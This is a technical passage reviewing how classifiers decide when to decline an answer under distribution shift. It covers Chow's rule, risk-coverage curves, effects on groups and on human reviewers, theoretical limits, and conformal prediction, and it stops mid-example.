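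A network's features may sometimes lack the information needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, and most did little better than guessing. In three of five tasks, even a classifier trained on the network's features, with labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials, had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. In the other two it reached 0.60, which left some room for a better detector. Detectors tended to do better where the networks' errors grew more, so the inputs they missed were often less harmful.

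Small changes in appearance are also hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that standard detectors did poorly on slightly altered ImageNet pictures. On larger changes, most had an AUROC of only 0.74 to 0.76. A new scanner may well cause such changes.

Generative detectors have improved since 2018, but unevenly. *DUO* (2026) tested several that use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Most were close to chance at telling CIFAR-10 from the similar photographs in CIFAR-100, but DUO's own method scored an AUROC of 0.876 and an earlier method scored 0.880.

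## How a system decides when to decline an answer

A confidence or novelty score can prevent failures only after someone chooses the value at which the system stops answering. The best threshold depends on the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from declining to answer.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that knows its true chances of being right. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs *d*. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *q* on average, while declining costs *d* in every case. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − *q* ≤ *d*, so the system should answer only if

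*q* ≥ 1 − *d*.

If *d* = 0.1, the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is ten times the penalty for referring the case to a radiologist, and the threshold is 90%. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.05, so the system should give it. An answer with an 80% chance has an average penalty of 0.2, so the system should decline.

The rule is useful only if declining carries a smaller penalty than guessing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that with two categories, a random guess is wrong half the time, so a system should never decline if the penalty for declining, *d*, is above 0.5. The rule also tolerates some error in the probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *d* is 0.2, a system only has to determine whether the probability that its answer is right is above 0.8, because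 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

An error in the confidence matters when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a classifier reports 95% confidence on each of 100 images from a new scanner but is right on only 60. With *d* = 0.1, the threshold is 90%, so the classifier answers all 100. The hospital expects five errors and gets 40. Sending every image to a radiologist would have been equivalent to 10 errors, because each referral counts as a tenth of an error.

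*Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each category, which worked better on remote-sensing images. But to set those thresholds well, developers need data showing which categories have misleading probabilities.

### Coverage, selective risk and the order of the cases

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the harm from a mistake or a handover is hard to quantify. Because of this difficulty, researchers often describe a selective system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

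Here is the curve for ten X-rays, starting with the one the classifier is most confident about and lowering the threshold one case at a time.

| Coverage | Confidence of the case just added | Its answer | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.96 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.94 | Wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.91 | Right | 1 | 20% |
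| 60% | 0.85 | Right | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.80 | Wrong | 2 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.72 | Right | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.65 | Wrong | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.55 | Wrong | 4 | 40% |

The error rate on the curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 17% and then rises unevenly to 40%, which is the classifier's error rate when it answers every case. A perfect ranking would put the six right answers first, keeping the error rate at zero up to 60% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between the actual and the perfect curve the selective classification gap. In the table, the gap is 17 percentage points at 60% coverage and zero at 80%, because the first eight cases include two errors in either ranking.

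Suppose the hospital's radiologists have time to read four of the ten images. The hospital can set the threshold by coverage, letting the classifier answer the six cases it is most confident about, of which it gets one wrong. This method depends only on how the cases rank by confidence. If a badly calibrated classifier moved every confidence nine tenths of the way to 1, so that 0.55 became 0.955, the same six cases would still rank highest.

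Chow's rule needs good calibration as well as a good ranking. With *d* = 0.1 and the original numbers, the classifier answers the five cases above 90%, and one error and five reviews give a total loss of 1.5. With the inflated numbers, all ten cases are above 90%, so it answers all of them, and the four errors give a total loss of 4.

Calibration without a good ranking isn't much help either. If the classifier reported 60% for all ten cases, like the constant classifier in the calibration example, Chow's rule would send all ten to the radiologists, which would make the classifier pointless. A hospital that set the threshold by coverage would have to pick the six cases at random.

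A recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order can't improve the risk-coverage curve. With more than two categories, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, but Rabanser and Papernot found that the effect was small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging the networks reorders the cases. No method can close the gap completely, because some images are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier.

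### Choosing a threshold from a sample

Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted users to be able to name an error rate and get a threshold that meets it. Their method needs a labelled sample that the network did not train on, and works as follows:

1. Sort the sample by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the *n* cases above the threshold and the *k* errors among them.
3. Find the largest true error rate *b* that is still plausible given so few errors.
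4. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

"Plausible" has an exact meaning in the third step. The method solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*. The left side is the probability of *k* errors or fewer in *n* cases if the true error rate is *b*, and δ is a small number that the user chooses. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the network makes no errors in 100 cases. Then (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.001, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6.7%. With no errors in 1,000 cases, the limit drops to 0.7%. The full method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries, since every extra attempt is another chance to be misled by luck.

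Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to ImageNet with δ = 0.001, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and as many again to test it. These are the results for ResNet-50, then a strong network:

| What counts as right | Target error | Coverage | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's first guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| The network's first guess | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| The network's first guess | 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
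| Any of its first five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| Any of its first five guesses | 5% | 88% | 4.6% |

The method met every target, but to get its first guess right 98% of the time, the network had to decline about three images in four. Networks of that period were overconfident, but plain softmax confidence was enough for these results because the method uses confidence only to rank the images. Softmax confidence also did better than dropout. When another network answered 60% of the images, its first guess was wrong on 10% of them with softmax confidence and on more than 20% with dropout.

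The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, so it wouldn't cover images from a new scanner.

### When familiar and unfamiliar questions mix

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied what happens when users ask a system some questions like those it trained on and some unlike them. They trained BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, to find answers in passages from a collection called SQuAD. They then tested it on mixtures of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included news articles and trivia. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the questions from the other collections.

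To be right on 80% of the questions it answered, the model could answer only 48.2% of all questions and had to decline the rest. If it had ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, it could have answered 74.9%. For 90% accuracy, the figures were 21.1% and 66.6%.

The cause was that the model's confidence was calibrated differently on the two halves. When its confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others. Two questions could therefore rank equally but have very different chances of a right answer. When all the test questions came from one source, plain confidence did about as well as the more elaborate method Kamath and colleagues developed. So a threshold set by coverage doesn't need calibration as long as any miscalibration affects all cases alike, but when cases come from mixed sources, miscalibration can distort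 the ranking.

Their method adds a second, much simpler model that uses the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the answer and passage to predict whether each answer is right. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third collection, always different from the one used in the test. Averaged over all 20 pairings of the other collections, coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%. Training the second model on SQuAD alone gave 53.7%, and using the extra questions to train the question-answering model itself gave 51.8%.

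Examples of the wrong kind of shift thus helped, but they closed less than half of the gap to a perfect ranking. The gain was largest when the third collection resembled the one in the test, and no other collection helped much with questions that require combining several facts. Coverage dropped to 51.7% when the second model did not use passage length. Passage length differs greatly between the collections, so the model may have partly learned to recognise which collection a question came from.

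Declining every unfamiliar question would have been a poor alternative, because the model got nearly half the questions right in some of the other collections.

### Who loses when a system declines more

Even on familiar data, a threshold for declining to answer can raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some of the people the system serves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect on five datasets where classifiers tend to pick up a misleading clue. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

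The invented figures below show how declining can hurt such a group. The larger group has 900 patients and the smaller one has 100. The hospital considers declining every case on which the network has low confidence.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Hesitant and right | Hesitant and wrong | Accuracy, all answered | Accuracy, hesitant cases declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger group** | 700 | 20 | 120 | 60 | 91% | 97% |
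| **Smaller group** | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 25% |
| **Everyone** | 710 | 50 | 150 | 90 | 86% | 93% |

In the larger group, most of the confident answers are right, so removing the low-confidence ones raises accuracy. In the smaller group, the misleading clue makes the network confidently wrong, and declining removes three quarters of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones, which lowers accuracy. The hospital sees overall accuracy rise from 86% to 93%.

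Jones and colleagues analysed how declining more often affects a group's accuracy. They used the margin, which equals the system's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering removes the cases with margins closest to zero, both positive and negative. They proved that if a group's margins follow one of a common class of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, declining more often raises accuracy on the remaining cases if the group's accuracy started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

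Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifier declined more cases. On celebrity photographs, where the misleading clue linked hair colour to gender, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier declined more. On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, that measure rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier declined half the cases, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

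Jones and colleagues then tried a training method that minimises the error on whichever group is doing worst. Classifiers trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before they declined anything, and declining then helped every group. The method requires group labels for the training data, so it can't protect a group that nobody has labelled.

### Recent results under shift

The problem persists in newer models. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect ranking widened as they distorted CIFAR-10 photographs more strongly, and was also wider on cancer images from hospitals outside the training data. In the tests of satellite-image models under simulated cloud and other shifts, *Beyond Accuracy* measured how much accuracy improved when a model declined the 10% of cases it was least confident about. The improvement shrank to zero as the shift got worse, and became negative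 for the most overconfident models, meaning the declined answers were right more often than the remaining ones.

Confidence can also fail to drop much when a system has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos, then removed two thirds of the frames. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly. Declining the less confident answers still lowered the error rate, but a fixed confidence threshold didn't make the model much more cautious when most of the frames were missing.

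In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds still keep errors within a target rate when the data shift. Two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, chose answers from fixed lists, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a message to a bank. The researchers set thresholds for an error target of 10% using familiar cases, two practice datasets and a method similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. They checked the errors in nine shifted settings with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model.

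| Score | Smaller model: tests over the target | Coverage | Larger model: tests over the target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |

The learned score also depends on the top option's lead over the second and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suspect this is why it did better, since one threshold on the highest probability may not suit both lists of two options and lists of 77. The improvement was substantial, with little or no loss of coverage.

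No score helped much on the hardest datasets, however. On two of them, 30% to 60% of answers were wrong even among the 5% in which the smaller model was most confident. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the target error rate to 5%, their full system met it in every test by declining nearly everything. Under shift, it answered no cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

They also tried adding a measure of novelty to the learned score, which made the thresholds less reliable. Training on the practice datasets had led the score to treat answers to unfamiliar inputs as likely to be wrong, but this pattern held for only some shifts. Used alone, distance from familiar data predicted errors little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

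Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, offer a way to use distance without treating everything unfamiliar as wrong. They start from a classical theorem in statistics, which implies that the best score for an input *x* is the ratio

*p*(*x* | the classifier is right) / *p*(*x* | the classifier is wrong).

By Bayes' rule, multiplying this ratio by the overall odds of being right gives the odds of being right on a particular input, so the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the true probability in Chow's rule. The ratio is hard to estimate. One of their methods compares a new input's Mahalanobis distance to the training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to those the classifier got wrong.

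The unusually bright but easy-to-classify X-ray in the earlier example set off the novelty detector because its brightness added 36 to the squared distance. Here, if brightness varies equally in both sets, it would add about the same amount to both distances and cancel out. Heng and Soh report that their scores consistently beat existing ones on image and language tasks where the appearance of the inputs changed but the categories did not. But the approach needs examples of mistakes, and a large network may make very few on its own training data. A new kind of input could also lead to mistakes unlike the old ones.

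Two studies from November 2026 looked at which cases a system declines. *Selective Prediction Intervals* trained models to predict a number, give a range around it and decide whether to decline, all at once. On unusual cases in 18 datasets, the share they declined rose by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for a rule that declines whenever the range is wide. However, more declining may not mean fewer errors, and some of the cases chosen as unusual were easier than the rest. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* tested models on molecules with unfamiliar core structures. Their abstentions went more to molecules in regions where the known values vary a lot than to novel ones.

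### Why most alarms can be false

When a system declines a case, somebody else has to handle it. Suppose a detector flags 90% of a classifier's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The classifier's error rate then determines how many of 10,000 cases the detector flags and what share of the flagged answers are actually wrong.

| Classifier's error rate | Errors | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
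|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

In general, if the detector flags a share *s* of the errors and a share *f* of the right answers, and the error rate is *r*, the share of alarms that are real is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

The detector is equally good in all three rows. When errors are rare, even a small share of the right answers outnumbers them. Improving the classifier therefore makes a larger share of the alarms false, and the people who respond to them may come to expect that nothing is wrong. For half the alarms to be real at an error rate of 1%, the detector could flag only about 0.9% of right answers.

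Alarms can be worth having even when most are false. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, reviewing the 585 alarms in the middle row costs as much as 58.5 errors and prevents 90. Reviewing the 509 alarms in the bottom row costs as much as about 51 errors and prevents only 9. Both calculations assume that the reviewer is always right.

A shift can also overwhelm the reviewers. If a new scanner raised the error rate from 1% to 20% and the detector worked as well as before, it would flag 2,200 cases in 10,000 instead of 585. A department with enough staff to review 600 would have to hire more people, let cases wait or raise the threshold for flagging a case just when errors had become more common.

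### How people handle the cases they get

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. It passed about 1% of the images to people, or roughly 1,000 a month. They estimated that checking these would take at most 3 hours, compared with 302 hours for every image. The 302-hour figure assumes ten seconds per image. At the one second they allow for easy images, checking everything would take about 33 hours, so the system would still save people most of the work.

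The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. More than half of its deferrals were therefore false alarms, but it had picked out images on which it did little better than guessing. People found these images hard too. Volunteers who had labelled the whole collection were about 96% accurate. Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 other people online and gave each of them 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was wrong on half. Without any information from the model, these participants got 58.4% right. On the images the model had got wrong, they did no better than chance without its answer, and seeing it made them do worse.

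The reviewer's mistakes affect the threshold because Chow's rule has to include them in *d*, the penalty for declining. If the penalty for a review is 0.1 and the reviewer is wrong on 20% of the declined cases, *d* is 0.3, and the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is at least 70%.

People's accuracy also depends on what the system tells them. Participants who were told only that the model had deferred were right 61.9% of the time, a small but statistically significant improvement. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy on average. On images the model had got wrong, people who saw its answer but weren't told it had deferred were right only 41.9% of the time.

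*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less welcome effect among 259 doctors and other clinicians. They chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one randomly chosen group saw all of a model's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

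| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or that the predictions still shown may have drawn attention away from the withheld one. They add that, in this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

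The study used an online survey, and every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which made the selection far better than any real system could manage. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference properly.

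Developers often estimate the accuracy of a selective system by combining its answers with decisions that people made earlier, without AI. This method assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would any other. In the Serengeti study, people did slightly better than estimated, and in the hospital study, they missed more of the treatments patients needed.

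## What can be guaranteed when future inputs are unknown

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees an error rate only for cases from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold. A hospital about to buy a new scanner would like a guarantee that covers the scanner's images before any have been taken. A short argument rules out the strongest such guarantee, but weaker ones are possible.

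### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a hospital has X-rays only from its old scanner, where pneumonia always means cloudiness above 5. In world A, the same rule holds on the new scanner. In world B, the new scanner makes every lung look cloudier, so pneumonia means cloudiness above 8.

1. The two worlds differ only on images from the new scanner, so they produce the same training data.
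2. Anything a program computes from the training data is therefore the same in both worlds, including the classifier, its confidence and any rule for giving warnings.
3. An image from the new scanner with cloudiness 6 shows pneumonia in world A and a healthy lung in world B.
4. So a system that answers is wrong in one of the worlds, and no computation on the training data can reveal which world the hospital is in.

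Guessing at random doesn't help. A guess that is right with probability *r* in world A is right with probability 1 − *r* in world B, so nobody can guarantee a better than 50% chance of being right. More images from the old scanner don't help either.

The classifier may still work on the new scanner, since the hospital may well be in world A. But to get a guarantee, the hospital has to do at least one of three things. It can make an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. It can look at some of the new images, which would show which world it is in if they came with correct diagnoses. Without diagnoses, the images can't identify the world, but they show how many cases fall between 5 and 8, where the two worlds disagree. Or it can have the system decline every case in that range.

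### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, defined a learning algorithm as reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" would meet this definition, so they also required that answer to be rare. Their method keeps every rule that fits the examples and answers "yes" or "no" only when all those rules agree. A program that had learned who counts as a dependent for income tax could decline to classify a great-great-great-granddaughter if the relatives between her and the taxpayer had all died.

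Reliability in this sense holds for every possible input, but the limit on how often the program declines to answer applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. If inputs came from a different distribution, the program would still never give a wrong answer, but it might decline to answer nearly all of them.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) limits how many times a learner may decline to answer, whatever inputs it receives. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each case, the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", and if it declines, it then sees the right answer. Apart from a small chance that the whole run fails, every answer must be accurate to within a set margin. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run.

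They illustrate this with a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With three patrons, Al, Bob and Cy, there are six possible rules, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker.

| Night | In the bar | Predictions of the remaining rules | Learner's output | Outcome | Rules left |
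|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Al and Bob | 2 fight, 4 no fight | I don't know | Fight | Al or Bob starts fights, Cy prevents them |
| 2 | Al, Bob and Cy | 2 no fight | No fight | No fight | The same two |
| 3 | Al | 1 fight, 1 no fight | I don't know | No fight | Bob starts fights, Cy prevents them |

The learner declines only when the remaining rules disagree, and the right answer then eliminates at least one of them. With a finite set of |*H*| rules, it therefore says "I don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times. For ten patrons there are 90 rules, so it says this at most 89 times, whereas a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might say it 1,024 times. On the second night, the learner had never seen all three patrons together, so a novelty detector might have flagged the group. The learner could still answer because the remaining rules all agreed.

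The guarantee holds only if the true rule is on the list. Suppose Al and Bob both start fights. The third night ends in a fight, and the learner concludes that Al is the only instigator. When Bob comes in alone, it wrongly predicts a quiet night and gives no warning. MYCIN had the same problem with organisms that its rules left out. Li, Littman and Walsh list learning without this assumption as an open problem.

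Noise makes the method costly, because a single observation no longer eliminates a rule. Suppose a certain group of patrons fights on some nights and not on others, and the learner must estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. The bound is then

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 738 nights of "I don't know" for that one group. An estimate within one percentage point takes about 18,400 nights.

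Even without noise, a learner that must never be wrong may have to decline many inputs when the set of possible rules is large. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the example of a rule that is positive for exactly one string of *n* bits, much like a password. A learner that answers "no" until it finds the string makes only one mistake, but one that must never be wrong has to decline every new string until then, up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is over a million for 20 bits.

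They show that allowing a single silent mistake reduces the bound on how often the learner declines to answer, for any finite set of rules *H*, from |*H*| − 1 to about √(2|*H*|). For a million rules, the bound falls from 999,999 to about 1,414. When few of the remaining rules disagree with the majority, the learner gives the majority's answer, so a mistake leaves few candidates. When many disagree, the learner declines, and the correct answer then eliminates many rules whichever side is right.

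The difficulty is much worse with neural networks. They can represent so many rules that, for almost any new image, some setting of the weights would probably fit the training data and give the opposite answer. A learner that answered only when all the rules that fit the training data agreed would decline to answer for nearly every image.

### Looking at the new inputs first

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner see a batch of new inputs, without the right answers, before it decides which to decline. The inputs may come from any distribution, or from an adversary who has inspected the classifier. If the learner chose what to decline without seeing them, an adversary could find one accepted input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. With the whole batch, the learner can detect a suspicious cluster even if each input looks ordinary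 on its own.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Search the allowed rules for one that agrees with the classifier on all the training cases but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree, then search again among the rest. Stop when no such rule exists.

Suppose the hospital's classifier uses a threshold of 5 for both scanners. If many new images have cloudiness between 5 and 8, the search finds the rule from world B, and the system declines those images. If hardly any do, the system answers them all, because it would rarely be wrong even in world B.

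When the search stops, the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the new inputs. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the rules in the search. If the classifier were wrong on a larger fraction, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have continued.

Rejectron also limits false alarms, but only on cases from the old distribution. There can be no fixed limit for the new inputs, since the data may leave all of them undetermined. With *n* training cases and *n* new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system wrongly answers at most a share 2ε of the new cases and declines at most a share ε of the old kind, where

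ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*.

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for rules of the form "positive between *a* and *b*". With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases of each kind, the guarantee for these simple rules is at most 26% errors and 13% false alarms. With a million of each, it is about 3% and 1.5%. The actual rates could be much lower, since the bound covers the worst case. For a large neural network, *d* is so big that the bound is usually meaningless. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the slow improvement is generally unavoidable. Halving the combined rate of errors and false alarms takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning.

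The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same and that one of the allowed rules is exactly right. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate below the order of √η, so an η of 1% could mean a combined rate of around 10%. In a small experiment, a classifier was trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm reached high accuracy, and most of the letters it declined to classify were capitals.

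### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require the algorithm to make a single decision about a whole batch of new inputs. It receives labelled training cases and the unlabelled new inputs, then either rejects the batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution must be at most ε, with high probability. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm must almost always accept, which prevents it from rejecting everything.

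One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of the features and of products of features. It rejects the batch if any moment up to degree *k* differs noticeably from its value in the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training data and classifies each case by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs must also be close on the new ones. For suitable kinds of rule, low training error therefore carries over to the new inputs.

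The guarantee requires no assumptions about the new inputs, only about the training inputs (for example, that they follow a bell curve in every direction) and the kind of rule that gives the right answers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later extended the approach to networks whose output can't change abruptly, provided that extreme training inputs are rare enough.

Certifying a classifier can also take far more computation than training one. For rules in which switching a feature on never turns a "yes" into a "no", known learning algorithms take roughly 2 to the power √*m* steps, where *m* is the number of features. Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm with their guarantee needs roughly 2 to the power *m* steps.

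The algorithm only has to accept a batch with the same distribution as the training inputs, so it may reject a harmless one, such as a batch of brighter images when the classifier ignores brightness. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting batches is equivalent to declining individual cases instead, as Rejectron does. An efficient algorithm for the first task could be converted into one for the second. Both are therefore believed to be intractable in general, even for rules that separate two categories with a flat boundary.

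### When nobody can see the new inputs

A novelty detector has to work without a batch of new inputs to learn from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied when any algorithm could learn, under this constraint, to detect novel inputs as well as the best possible detector. They found a condition that every learnable case must satisfy and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings.

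One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones are of a type that looks the same in both groups. A detector must either accept or flag that type.

| Mix of 1,000 images | Errors if it accepts the shared type | Errors if it flags the shared type |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar, 100 unfamiliar | 50 | 180 |
| 500 familiar, 500 unfamiliar | 250 | 100 |

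No detector can avoid errors on these images. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar images will be, and the training data don't show that.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, the detector may be unable to learn where the familiar region ends. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection isn't always learnable then, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one pair of distributions to another. It becomes learnable under further assumptions, such as that the familiar inputs fill a convex region. Any point between two familiar inputs is then familiar too, so the detector can fill in the gaps between its training examples.

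Detectors may still be useful despite these theorems, which concern learning that must succeed for every distribution in a large family. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. If a developer knows something about future inputs, detection may be learnable, but the developer has to justify that knowledge with evidence from outside the training data.

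### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use any classifier, including a large neural network, to produce a set of categories that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the labelled cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable.

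Suppose a hospital has nine X-rays that the classifier did not train on, all with known diagnoses, and wants 80% of the classifier's sets of possible diagnoses to contain the right one, so α = 0.2. Each X-ray's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the right diagnosis. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The threshold is the score whose position in this list is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary, or 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.60, so the set for a new image includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40.

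If the classifier gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 97%, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it gives the two diagnoses 55% and 45%, the set contains both, and the system can pass the case to a radiologist. The guarantee holds because the new image's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis.

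The 80% coverage guarantee applies to all the sets together, not separately to the cases the system answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 images get both possible diagnoses and 600 get one. The sets with both always contain the correct diagnosis, so all 200 permitted misses could fall among the 600 single diagnoses, for an error rate of 33%. Saeed and colleagues tested a conformal rule that answered only when the set contained one option, with α = 0.1. Under distribution shift, its error rate on answered cases averaged 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger.

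For BASC, the method that asks a language model each question twice, Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the confidence matches how often the model would agree with its own answer. This guarantee also doesn't cover correctness. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, BASC's confidence can be near 100% without violating the guarantee.

A new scanner breaks the exchangeability between the calibration images and the new ones. If the classifier assigns the right diagnosis a probability of only 3% on many new images, that diagnosis scores 0.97 on each of them. This exceeds the threshold, so the prediction sets for those images leave out the right diagnosis and contain only the wrong one.

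Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs, provided the right answer for a given input stays the same. It weights each labelled case by the share of its type in the new data divided by the share in the old data. Suppose 20% of patients at the old hospital were children and 60% at a new clinic are. Each child has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each adult 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the scores of 0.60 and 0.90 belong to the only two children among the nine labelled cases, the nine weights add up to 9.5.

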